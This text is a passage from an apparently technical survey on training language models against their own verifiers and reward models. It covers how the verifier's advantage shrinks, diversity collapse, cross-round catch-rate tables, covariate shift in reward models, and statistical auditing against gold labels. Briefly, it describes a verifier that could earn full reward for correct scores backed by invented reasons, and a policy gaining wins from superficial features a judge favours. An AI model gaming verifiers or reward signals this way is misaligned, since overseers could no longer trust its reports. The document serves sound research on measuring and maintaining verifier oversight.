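In another case, Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the accuracy gap turned negative after eight epochs, meaning that the responses the verifier picked were less accurate than single unfiltered responses. Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is their length adjustment, which favors long responses that may repeat themselves. The exponential curve still fitted the uncertainties well in these cases, so a good fit does not show that the verifier is choosing correct answers.

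To test the effect of new information, they also replaced some of the model's own selections with solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, this raised final accuracy above that of self-training alone by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, the changes were +0.1 for Phi-4-mini and −0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. The results differed little whether the outside solutions arrived early, late or evenly throughout. The benefit seemed to depend on whether those solutions were better than the model's own selections. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, they were slightly worse.

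### Loss of diversity

Song and colleagues suggest that the gap closes because the model's answers become too alike. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The model solved more problems on the first attempt, but it no longer solved some problems that it had previously solved once in many attempts.

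Training a model on its own judgments could close the gap because filtering changes accuracy only on questions where the model produces both right and wrong answers. Once every attempt at a question gives the same answer, filtering can't improve accuracy, even with a perfect verifier. Song and colleagues suspect that the verifier rejects rare correct answers, so the model converges on common wrong ones.

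One experiment tested part of this explanation by training the 7B model with other verifiers. Pass@k at large k did not fall with gold labels, but it did with the 72B model as a fixed verifier, because that model still accepted some wrong answers. This result links wrong verdicts to lost diversity. It does not show that lost diversity closed the gap, since the experiment measured pass@k and not the model's ability to judge its own work.

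Later work shows that diversity can shrink even when every verdict is correct. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4B model to write small text-editing programs, which an interpreter checked exactly. After two rounds, the share of easier tasks solved within 8 attempts had risen from 46% to 53%, but the share solved within 64 had fallen from 68% to 61.5%. The original model also did better than the trained model at 64 attempts in all four independent training runs. The study was small and covered only one model and one kind of task.

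*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a reason pass@k can fall in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which can be close to its maximum even when p is small. At p = 0.05, pass@64 is already 96%, so further training on that problem can hardly raise it. But the same training makes the model's output more concentrated, and its success rate on another problem can drop from 2% to zero, which lowers pass@64 on that problem from 73% to zero. A fall in pass@k is therefore a reason to check the verifier, but not evidence that the verifier has failed.

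Strozzi's experiment also shows how concentration makes a verifier less useful. He trained a second model, a critic, to choose among programs that had passed the visible tests. The critic raised accuracy by 9.1 points, and the whole gain came from tasks where these programs behaved differently on hidden inputs. Such tasks became rarer as the generator trained, so the critic could improve accuracy on fewer of them.

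### Failed, or absorbed?

A gap near zero means that filtering the current model's solutions no longer helps. The verifier may have become less accurate, or training may have taught the generator to avoid the errors that the verifier catches.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical account of absorption, which it calls sharpening. A model could find its best responses by generating many and scoring them all, but it would have to repeat that search every time. Self-training does the search in advance and shifts the model toward the responses it already scores highly, so searching again afterward adds little.

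The gap can fall to zero even if the verifier has not changed. In the invented example from the first section, the verifier accepted 54 of 60 correct solutions and 12 of 40 wrong ones. Suppose that the generator learns to reproduce exactly this accepted mix, and that the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same kind of solution. The new generator is right 82% of the time, and the verifier accepts all of its solutions. The gap and the catch rate on new solutions are then both zero, but the verifier would still catch 28 of the 40 wrong solutions in the original set.

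Separating the two explanations therefore requires the comparison of fresh and old samples from the first section, because a verifier whose knowledge the generator has absorbed still does well on the old ones. The old samples can come from another model, or from the original generator if they answer problems kept out of training. Gold-labeled accuracy, after accounting for formatting, shows whether the generator absorbed the verifier's knowledge. For each round, Song and colleagues report accuracy, the gap and pass@k, which cannot separate the two explanations.

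Their cross-verification experiment shows why it is useful to vary the generator and verifier separately. They paired Llama-2 models of different sizes as generators and verifiers, without further training, and did the same with Qwen-2. The gap grew with verifier size for a given generator and shrank with generator size for a given verifier. When a small model checked a large one, the gap was not always positive.

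The second trend is partly arithmetic, because an accurate generator leaves less to fix. Song and colleagues attribute the trend to errors that are harder to detect, which fits what Zhou and colleagues later found with newer models. So a verifier whose ability stays the same can lose its advantage because the generator improves, which is a third possibility besides deterioration and absorption.

The best available evidence for absorption comes from comparing finished models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested how well models check their own solutions and those of other model families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which were trained extensively in reasoning, gained very little from checking their own solutions but considerably more from checking other families'. A possible reason is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96%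 of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found that more accurate solvers accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in the same family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. This is more informative than the small gains, which would shrink anyway as a solver's accuracy rose. It suggests that strong models can recognize errors in general but miss the ones that remain in their own work. But the study compared different models with different training histories, so it cannot show that absorption closed the gap in Song and colleagues' runs.

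### Facts

Some tasks have no gap to begin with. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. No model gained a full point, and several lost accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, and that checking an answer draws on the same knowledge as giving it.

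In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to tell the true answer from a false one before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more training, although Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. The training loss fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

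The gap could also reopen even as verification got worse. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the earlier answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. A growing gap therefore does not prove that the verifier is improving, so generation and verification need to be measured separately.

They then changed the answers to the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models now gave the new answers, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new and the old ones. Nothing in the training data had marked the old answers as false. If the same happens in co-training with shared weights, a generator could stop making an error while the verifier kept accepting it.

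These results differ from Song and colleagues' partly because the tests differ. Davidson and colleagues mainly asked models to judge answers that the researchers supplied. On basketball scores from around 2013, for example, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. But the incorrect scores were not its own, and a model may reject a false score that someone else proposes yet accept the one it would have given. To improve by training on its own judgments, it would have to be able to reject its own errors.

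## Testing each verifier on fresh and on old samples

A verifier's advantage over its generator can shrink for several reasons, and testing only the latest verifier on the latest generator can't separate them. Researchers can learn more by saving every generator and verifier in a run, then testing each verifier on each generator's solutions.

### The cross-round table

Suppose verifier t trains on solutions from generator t, and generator t then trains against verifier t to become generator t + 1. The cross-round table has a row for each verifier and a column for each generator. Cell (i, j) contains A(i, j), the catch rate of verifier i on generator j's wrong solutions. A second table with the same layout holds the correct-acceptance rates, since neither rate is enough on its own.

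The diagonal cells, A(t, t), describe the current pair. Verifier t has already trained on work by generator t, but not on the solutions in the test.

The cell just ahead of the diagonal, A(t, t + 1), pairs a verifier with a generator whose samples it has not yet trained on. Generator t + 1 finished training while verifier t was setting the rewards, so this cell shows how many errors the verifier was missing just before its next update. A run that tests only after verifier updates does not record this figure.

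The cells that pair a verifier with an earlier generator show whether the verifier has forgotten old errors. If A(3, 1) is lower than A(1, 1), verifier 3 misses some of generator 1's errors that verifier 1 caught, and the generator could start making them again without losing reward. Chen and Pan tested shared-weight image models by having every checkpoint score the same set of outputs, which is equivalent to one column of this table.

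Within each column, the solutions stay the same and only the verifier changes, so a catch rate that falls down a column means that the verifier has deteriorated. Within each row, only the generator changes. If catch rates fall across the rows but hold steady or rise down the columns, either the generator has absorbed the verifier's knowledge or the generator's errors have become harder to detect. A verifier that isn't used in training can help separate these cases. If its catch rate also falls across generators, the errors are probably harder to detect in general. If only the training verifier's catch rate falls, the remaining errors are mostly ones that this verifier misses.

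The first row resembles a record of a frozen verifier, but the later generators in the table trained against updated verifiers rather than verifier 1. The row therefore can't replace the frozen-verifier runs in *RL Tango* or Li and colleagues' study.

The full table needs no more gold labels than one audit per round, because each solution is labeled only once. Ten rounds with 500 solutions each require 5,000 labels and 50,000 verdicts. A version with fewer verdicts keeps three cells per round: A(t, t), A(t, t + 1) and A(t, 1). For the time between measurements, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, the rejection rate and disagreement among verifiers. None of these needs gold labels, and a sudden change in one is a reason to measure early.

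### Splitting a round's change in two

Between one round and the next, the current pair's catch rate changes by A(t + 1, t + 1) − A(t, t). Adding and subtracting A(t, t + 1) splits this change into two parts:

A(t + 1, t + 1) − A(t, t) = [A(t, t + 1) − A(t, t)] + [A(t + 1, t + 1) − A(t, t + 1)].

The first bracket, the policy shift, compares the same verifier's catch rate on the old and new generators. It is negative when the verifier misses more of the new generator's errors. The second bracket, verifier learning, compares the catch rate before and after the verifier's update on the same solutions. The catch rate is maintained only if verifier learning offsets any loss from the policy shift.

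The calculation could instead use A(t + 1, t), which changes the verifier before the generator. The total is the same, but the sizes of the two parts usually change. Using A(t, t + 1) matches the training order when the generator updates first. If one update trains both roles, neither order is more correct, so researchers should state which one they used.

### An example with three rounds

These invented catch rates come from a run in which every verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions.

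| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | 70% | 52% | 40% |
| Verifier 2 | 76% | 62% | 46% |
| Verifier 3 | 80% | 70% | 54% |

A team that tested its verifiers only on generator 1's solutions would see the catch rate rise from 70% to 76% and then 80%. This improvement is real, since each verifier beats its predecessor on every generator's solutions. But on the current generator's solutions, the catch rate falls from 70% to 62% and then 54%.

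Between rounds 1 and 2, the policy shift is 52 − 70 = −18 points and verifier learning is 62 − 52 = +10. Between rounds 2 and 3, they are −16 and +8. The verifier improves with training in every round but regains only about half of the points it loses when the generator changes. It still has an advantage over generator 3, because 0.90 + 0.54 is greater than 1, but that advantage is shrinking.

If we change the verifier first, the change from round 1 to round 2 splits into +6 for verifier learning (76 − 70) and −14 for the policy shift (62 − 76). Verifier learning looks smaller in this order because verifier 2 improved more on generator 2's errors than on generator 1's.

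The opposite pattern is also possible. If verifier 3's row were 50%, 58% and 70%, the current pair would score as well as the pair in round 1, but the verifier would no longer catch many of the old errors.

### Keeping the columns comparable

Every generator should answer the same prompts. Otherwise, the scores in one column may be lower only because its prompts were harder. The verifier must not have trained on these prompts, since it might rely on a memorized answer instead of checking the reasoning.

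One could object that only accuracy on the training prompts matters, because training uses the verifier only on those prompts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue this about scoring models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, so they measured accuracy on the training prompts. They found nearly identical accuracy on separate test prompts, but the policy they tested had not yet trained on either set.

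Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions make the two rates about equally precise, and they are essential if the table contains overall accuracy.

Even the catch rate depends on how a generator's errors are split between easy and hard problems. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of errors on easy problems and 40% on hard ones. If half of generator 1's errors are on easy problems, the catch rate is 60%. Generator 2 has learned to solve most of the easy problems, so only a tenth of its errors are on them, and the catch rate is 44%. The policy shift is −16 points, although neither kind of error has become harder to catch. Splitting the results by difficulty shows this, as long as the difficulty levels are fixed in advance, because levels based on each new generator's success rate would shift with the generator.

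In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) show how much a problem's difficulty can affect a judge's error. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, and the reward for each answer was a frozen judge's estimate of the probability that it was correct. On the full training set, the judge's average estimate was slightly below the true accuracy. On problems that the original model mostly failed, the average estimate was 0.28, far above the true accuracy of 0.17.

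### Covariate shift

The mix of proofs that the verifier sees changes between rounds, but whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on which generator wrote it. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same.

A verifier that had learned the rule exactly would judge every generator's samples correctly. Covariate shift does lasting damage when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the rule everywhere. Training then finds the parameters that best fit the samples it has, but other samples would be fitted best by different parameters. For example, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve can be close there and far off further along, and adding more points from the first stretch won't help.

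*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies this argument to reward models. A reward model is similar to a verifier, but it gives a response a score instead of a verdict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, which would be 50% if it guessed at random.

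Let L_t(θ) be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs written by policy t. If θ₁ minimizes the loss for policy 1 and θ_t minimizes it for policy t, then by definition

L_t(θ₁) ≥ L_t(θ_t).

Ackermann and colleagues point out that the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. After that, a reward model trained on policy 1's responses is worse for the current policy than it could be, and even unlimited data from policy 1 would not fix this.

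Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labeled pairs but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. For a pair of responses y and y′, the weight is

w = π_t(y) π_t(y′) / (π₁(y) π₁(y′)),

where π_t(y) is the probability that policy t gives response y to the prompt. This technique, called importance weighting, needs no new responses or labels.

They first tested it on a toy problem with a bumpy, two-dimensional reward surface and a reward model with only four hidden units. Without the correction, the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's samples soon dropped, and the true reward rose, then fell. Retraining with importance weights made the reward model accurate again near the current policy. After three cycles, the policy was close to optimal.

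For language models, Ackermann and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as is common in this research. On a summarization task, they measured how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, won 62.9% of comparisons. Retraining the reward model once raised this to 71.4%, and retraining it twice raised it to 73.6%. A Qwen2.5 model went from 80.5% to 89.6% with two retrainings. The gain was smaller on a chatbot task, where the same Qwen model went from 66.1% to 69.5%.

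But the reward model's new weights may explain only part of these gains. RLHF usually penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference point, its starting policy. The new method resets that reference point to the latest policy after each retraining of the reward model. In a test with one random seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with two retrainings reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward model.

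The importance weighting was also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating, so a pair that the current policy was 10²⁰ times less likely to write than the original policy still had a weight of about 0.955. They measured the reward model's accuracy on current samples only in the toy problem. The language-model experiments show that the method produced better policies, but they don't directly show that the reward model had become accurate on those policies' samples.

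### Retraining on the newest samples

The more obvious remedy is to label new responses from the latest policy. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022, repeatedly collecting human preferences, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), Bai's team was the first to do so, and wanted to fix reward models that were unreliable on high-scoring responses because they had been trained on too few of these.

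Wolf and colleagues studied the process over four rounds with a small policy and a gold reward model in place of people. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, though most versions improved little after the third. The policy also shifted within each round, and once it had moved far from its starting point, the two sets of scores diverged again, fastest in the first round.

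Training the reward model on preferences from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having more data rather than from old samples preventing forgetting, because a mixture of old and new data no larger than a single round's did only slightly better than the latest data alone.

Human labels are expensive, so Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, tried to update the reward model without new ones. They noted that PPO more than doubled the average response length, which took the policy's output far from the reward model's training data. In their more successful method, the trained policy writes ten responses to each instruction, and another model groups them by meaning. If one group is large enough, the reward model learns to prefer a response from that group to one from outside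 it. These preference labels come from a majority vote, so they have the same weaknesses as other pseudo-labels.

Lang and colleagues' policy won 50.2% of simulated comparisons against a reference model, while PPO won 46.8%. With human judges, it won 57.4% and PPO won 55.1%. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. On summarization with Pythia, it averaged 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, and its results varied widely between random seeds.

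*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's current responses during PPO. The resulting policy achieved higher true reward than one trained with a fixed reward model. As in Lang and colleagues' study, this result is about the finished policy, so it is only indirect evidence about the reward model's accuracy on fresh samples.

### What fixed benchmarks can predict

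A fixed benchmark is a single column of the cross-round table, usually with solutions from models outside the run. It can show that a verifier has become worse, but its scores may be a poor measure of how well the current verifier judges the current generator's solutions.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that its benchmark predicted a reward model's performance well when the generator stayed the same but poorly when the generator was training. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 responses from one unchanging generator, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. In PPO training with 17 reward models, the benchmark helped identify the weak ones, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy's did much worse, even with top benchmark scores. Other benchmarks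 showed the same pattern.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a more severe failure. Two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar scores on three benchmarks. The paper used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Razin and colleagues trained five reward models, varying the share of training pairs generated by the policy. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a fixed dataset of other models' responses. The researchers then tested each reward model on responses from the policy before its reinforcement learning began and on responses from UltraFeedback.

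| Training pairs written by the policy | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on the fixed dataset | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |

The two tests rank the reward models in almost opposite orders. The model that did best on the fixed dataset did worst on the policy's own responses and was a poor guide for training, so anyone choosing by the fixed dataset would have picked the wrong one. As expected, each model did well on the kind of data it had learned from. Replacing a quarter of the policy's pairs in a reward model's training data with pairs from the fixed dataset lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by only 0.4 points and raised it on the fixed dataset by about 10.

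Accuracy on fresh samples isn't enough for a reward model, either. Razin and colleagues also built one that ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses nearly the same reward. Because the differences in reward were so small, training with it improved the policy more slowly than training with less accurate models. This is less of a problem with accept-or-reject verdicts, where the average difference in reward between right and wrong solutions is a + c − 1.

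In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the reward model's training data also affected the final policy. The policy's win rate was 26.8% when the reward model was trained on responses from the policy's own starting model, 22.4% when it was trained on responses from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 30.7% when it was trained on both. But on HealthBench, a more objective test, training on both did no better than training on the starting model's responses alone, so the paper attributes the extra wins to superficial features that the judge model favors.

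These comparisons use samples from before or after training, but Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated two frozen judges throughout training, on 25,600 of the policy's own answers in each run. The judges shared a 27-billion-parameter base model but produced their probabilities differently. On a benchmark of other models' responses in five subjects, the better judge ranked a correct answer above a wrong one with probability 0.81, and the other with probability 0.71. On the policy's mathematics answers, the figures were 0.96 and 0.94.

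Calibration error is the average difference between a judge's stated probabilities and how often the answers were correct. The two judges' errors were close on the benchmark's mathematics questions, at 0.048 and 0.062, but further apart on the policy's own answers, at 0.074 and 0.141. In both ranking and calibration, the judge that did better on the benchmark also did better on the policy's answers, but its lead in ranking was much smaller there and its lead in calibration was much larger.

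In a separate 50-step run on hard problems, the better judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout. This shows that a frozen verifier doesn't always miss more errors as the policy trains, but the conditions were favorable. The judge was much larger than the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and the policy's accuracy on separate problems rose by only 1.9 points. The company that built the judge also ran the tests.

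Developers may train a reward model on fresh samples but still judge it mainly on old ones. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates a reward model during reinforcement learning with the current policy's responses, which the reward model sorts into better and worse by its own scores. The reward model's average accuracy on six fixed benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. This doesn't show that it kept up with the policy, because in the three-round example the verifier's accuracy on old samples also rose while it fell behind the current generator. The stronger evidence is that policies trained with the improved reward model also did better, with a win rate of 33.9% instead of 30.2% on Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult prompts.

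## Auditing verdicts against gold labels

Each catch rate in a cross-round table is an estimate from a limited number of gold-labeled solutions, and it becomes less precise as the generator makes fewer errors. Mistakes in the gold labels also distort it more when wrong solutions are scarce.

### Drawing and labeling the sample

An audit of one round takes five steps.

1. Save the current generator and verifier. Have the generator solve held-out problems with the same sampling settings as in training, because other settings could change its mix of errors.
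2. Run the verifier on every solution and store the verdicts. Verdicts are cheap, so this pool can contain thousands of solutions.
3. Draw one random sample from the accepted solutions and another from the rejected ones. Record the sizes of both groups and both samples.
4. Shuffle the samples together and send them to the labelers without the verdicts, the verifier's comments or the round number.
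5. Weight the labels so that they represent the whole pool, and report both rates with intervals.

Hiding the verdicts keeps the verifier from influencing the labels. When collecting training data, Shao and colleagues instead gave experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof to help them spot problems. That saves time, but experts who start from these analyses may overlook errors the verifier missed. In an audit, leaving those errors out of the labels would inflate the verifier's catch rate.

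*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is a good model of blind grading. It tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems and replaced the systems' names with random animal names. Two or three specialists then graded each solution on a four-level scale, from essentially flawless to rejected. Producing such labels takes many experts, and this project needed 30 referees to grade 39 solutions.

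### How few errors a random sample contains

At 95% policy accuracy, a random sample of 200 solutions contains 10 wrong ones on average, but could easily contain 5 or 16. If there are 10 and the verifier catches 8, the observed catch rate is 80%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is roughly 49% to 94%, so the verifier could be missing half of the errors or almost none.

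Detecting a change between two rounds takes far more. To compare catch rates c₁ and c₂, the number of wrong solutions needed in each round is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₁ − c₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 wrong solutions per round. At 95% policy accuracy, finding that many takes about 5,800 randomly chosen solutions per round. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes only about 36 wrong solutions, or 720 random ones, so a modest audit can detect a collapse but not a gradual decline.

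The formula assumes that solutions are independent, but several attempts at one problem often share the same mistake. If an audit contains eight wrong solutions per problem and the verdicts on them have a correlation of 0.3, the 290 wrong solutions carry only as much information as about 94 independent ones. Using more problems with fewer attempts at each avoids most of this loss.

Rerunning the verifier on the same solutions doesn't replace testing it on new ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) averages three trials on a set of 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. Averaging reduces noise from the verifier's randomness, but each invalid proof still accounts for 10 percentage points of the catch rate.

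Comparing two verifiers takes fewer gold labels because both can judge the same labeled solutions. Suppose that, of all wrong solutions, the old verifier alone catches 15% and the new one alone catches 5%. The catch rate has again fallen by ten points, but about 155 wrong solutions are now enough to detect the drop. Labels can be reused this way down a column of the cross-round table, where the generator stays the same, but comparing generators requires new solutions and new labels.

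### What sampling by verdict saves

Rejected solutions are wrong much more often than accepted ones, so labeling more of them seems like an easy way to find wrong solutions. In an invented pool of 10,000 fresh solutions, 9,500 are correct. The verifier accepts 95% of the correct solutions and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. It accepts 9,125 solutions, including 100 wrong ones, and rejects 875, including 400 wrong ones. Nearly half of the rejected solutions are wrong, compared with about 1% of the accepted ones.

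Suppose a verifier accepts 9,125 solutions and rejects 875. An audit labels 800 of the accepted solutions and finds 9 wrong, then labels 200 of the rejected ones and finds 91 wrong. The unweighted catch rate is 91 of 100 wrong solutions, or 91%, which is far too high because the audit oversampled rejections. Each labeled rejection represents 875/200 ≈ 4.4 solutions in the pool, and each labeled acceptance represents 9,125/800 ≈ 11.4. Weighting the counts gives about 398 wrong solutions rejected and 103 accepted, for a catch rate of 79.5%.

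The next table gives the expected 95% margins of error for three ways to spend 1,000 labels on this pool.

| Labels on accepted / rejected solutions | Catch rate | Correct-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 912 / 88 (simple random sample) | ±11.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| 800 / 200 | ±10.9 points | ±0.7 points |
| 500 / 500 | ±13.5 points | ±0.5 points |

Labeling extra rejections cuts the margin of error for the correct-acceptance rate by at least half, because all false rejections are in that group. It hardly helps with the catch rate, and splitting the labels evenly between accepted and rejected solutions makes that estimate worse. The catch rate depends mainly on the number of missed errors, which are rare among the accepted solutions. Even the best possible split by verdict would need only about 10% fewer labels than a simple random sample for the same precision.

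An audit can save more labels if another signal shows which acceptances are doubtful. One such signal is disagreement between repeated runs of the verifier, which *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used to choose proofs for experts to label. Suppose that a tenth of the accepted solutions in the invented pool draw mixed verdicts and that this tenth contains 70 of the 100 missed errors. An audit that samples this group more heavily, and weights the results accordingly, could estimate the catch rate as precisely as a simple random sample with about 40% fewer labels. It must still sample the solutions that every run accepted, because they contain the errors that the verifier misses every time.

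### Testing in every round

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about one comparison in 20 when nothing has changed. Over ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over 20 comparisons, it is about 64%. A team that audits every round of a long run will probably find a significant drop at some point, even if nothing has changed.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten, each test has to meet a 0.5% threshold, and detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 490 wrong solutions per round instead of 290. Another option is to draw a second sample whenever a test shows a drop, and raise an alarm only if the second sample shows it too. This cuts the chance of a false alarm over ten rounds to about 2.5%, but the chance of detecting a real ten-point fall also drops, from 80% to 64%.

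If the concern is a steady decline, a single test for a trend across all rounds is more efficient, but it gives an answer only after the last round. For a catch rate that falls evenly from 80% to 70% over ten rounds, about 145 wrong solutions per round give 80% power. Teams should choose which rule to use before seeing the results.

### When the gold label is wrong

Answer keys can't be used to detect faulty reasoning, which may be common even behind correct answers. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro could reach correct answers to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but its derivations often had errors and gaps. Answering directly, it earned 13 of 42 points. In an audit by answer key, rejecting correct answers because of faulty reasoning would lower a verifier's correct-acceptance rate,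 while accepting them would raise it.

Answer-matching programs can also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose rejections were wrong 38.5% of the time. If an audit used that checker's rejections as its "wrong" solutions, a verifier that caught 80% of actual errors and accepted 90% of correct solutions would appear to catch only 53% of errors.

Even a low rate of such mistakes can make an unchanged verifier appear to get worse as the generator improves. Suppose a verifier always catches 80% of errors and accepts 95% of correct solutions, but 2% of correct solutions are labeled "wrong". When the generator is right 70% of the time, the measured catch rate is 77%. When the generator is right 95% of the time, the measured rate falls to 59%, because mislabeled solutions now make up more than a quarter of those labeled "wrong".

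Experts can check the reasoning, but they may apply different standards. Huang and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it scored 7 out of 7. In First Proof, a solution that needed minor revisions passed. A proof with a small, fixable gap could therefore be marked wrong in one study and marked correct in the other. Some First Proof referees also had to ask the editors where the boundaries between the four grades were.

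Verifiers differ from experts in the same way. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious error. The benchmark's experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. Reading to the end is better than stopping at the first error, which may be trivial, and separating the errors lets researchers calculate the catch rate for fatal errors alone.

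Experts also miss errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which a verifier had rejected an olympiad proof that the original graders marked correct. The verifier had found a critical error that the graders overlooked in 8 of 10 cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 9 of 20 for GPT-5 and 10 of 20 for GPT-5-mini. The much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in only 1 of 20, and 18 of its objections were nonsense. So the same labels can be good enough to audit a weak verifier but not a strong one.

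Researchers reviewed only one kind of disagreement, so the corrections could only improve the verifiers' scores. They did not look for flawed proofs that both the graders and the verifier had accepted, and these inflate the verifier's score. If a verifier misses 10 of 50 flawed proofs and the graders miss 5 of the same 10, the measured catch rate is 40 out of 45, or 89%, instead of 80%.

A second expert should therefore check the cases where verdict and label disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. Checking only the disagreements can still reveal which kind of mistake is more common. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 17 disagreements between a proof verifier and GPT-5.4. The verifier was right in 4 and wrong in 13, and 10 of its mistakes were false acceptances, mostly of proofs that left out an important step.

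Using several AI models as labelers is cheaper, but their agreement is a poor substitute for a gold label. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* that pairs of open-weight models auditing proofs agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. They also point out that agreement measures consistency rather than accuracy, so even high agreement would not have shown that the models were right.

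### DeepSeekMath-V2: when expert labels run short

DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, is a prominent attempt to keep a verifier ahead of its generator on problems without answer keys. Shao and colleagues started with 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and refined them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample. They gave 1 to a complete, rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed proof.

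The verifier learned to predict these scores. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was the verifier's, provided its answer had the right format. A verifier could therefore give a flawed proof the right low score for an invented reason and still earn the full reward.

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with meta-verification, which checks the verifier's criticism of a proof. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those ratings. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier no longer received full reward for a correct score with invented reasons.

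On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting expert scores stayed the same. This is evidence that the verifier gave better reasons, but not that it caught more errors. The quality ratings also came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings were part of the verifier's training reward. The meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious ones, so the quality figure doesn't account for missed errors, although the other part of the reward does penalize them.

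Kong and colleagues later trained a verifier in a similar way, but their meta-verifier could compare each analysis with an expert's. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier had a catch rate of 72.1% when it was rewarded for good reasons as well as correct verdicts, and 67.3% when it was rewarded for correct verdicts alone. The correct-acceptance rate was about the same in both cases. With so few proofs, this difference in catch rate is weak evidence that better reasons lead to better verdicts.

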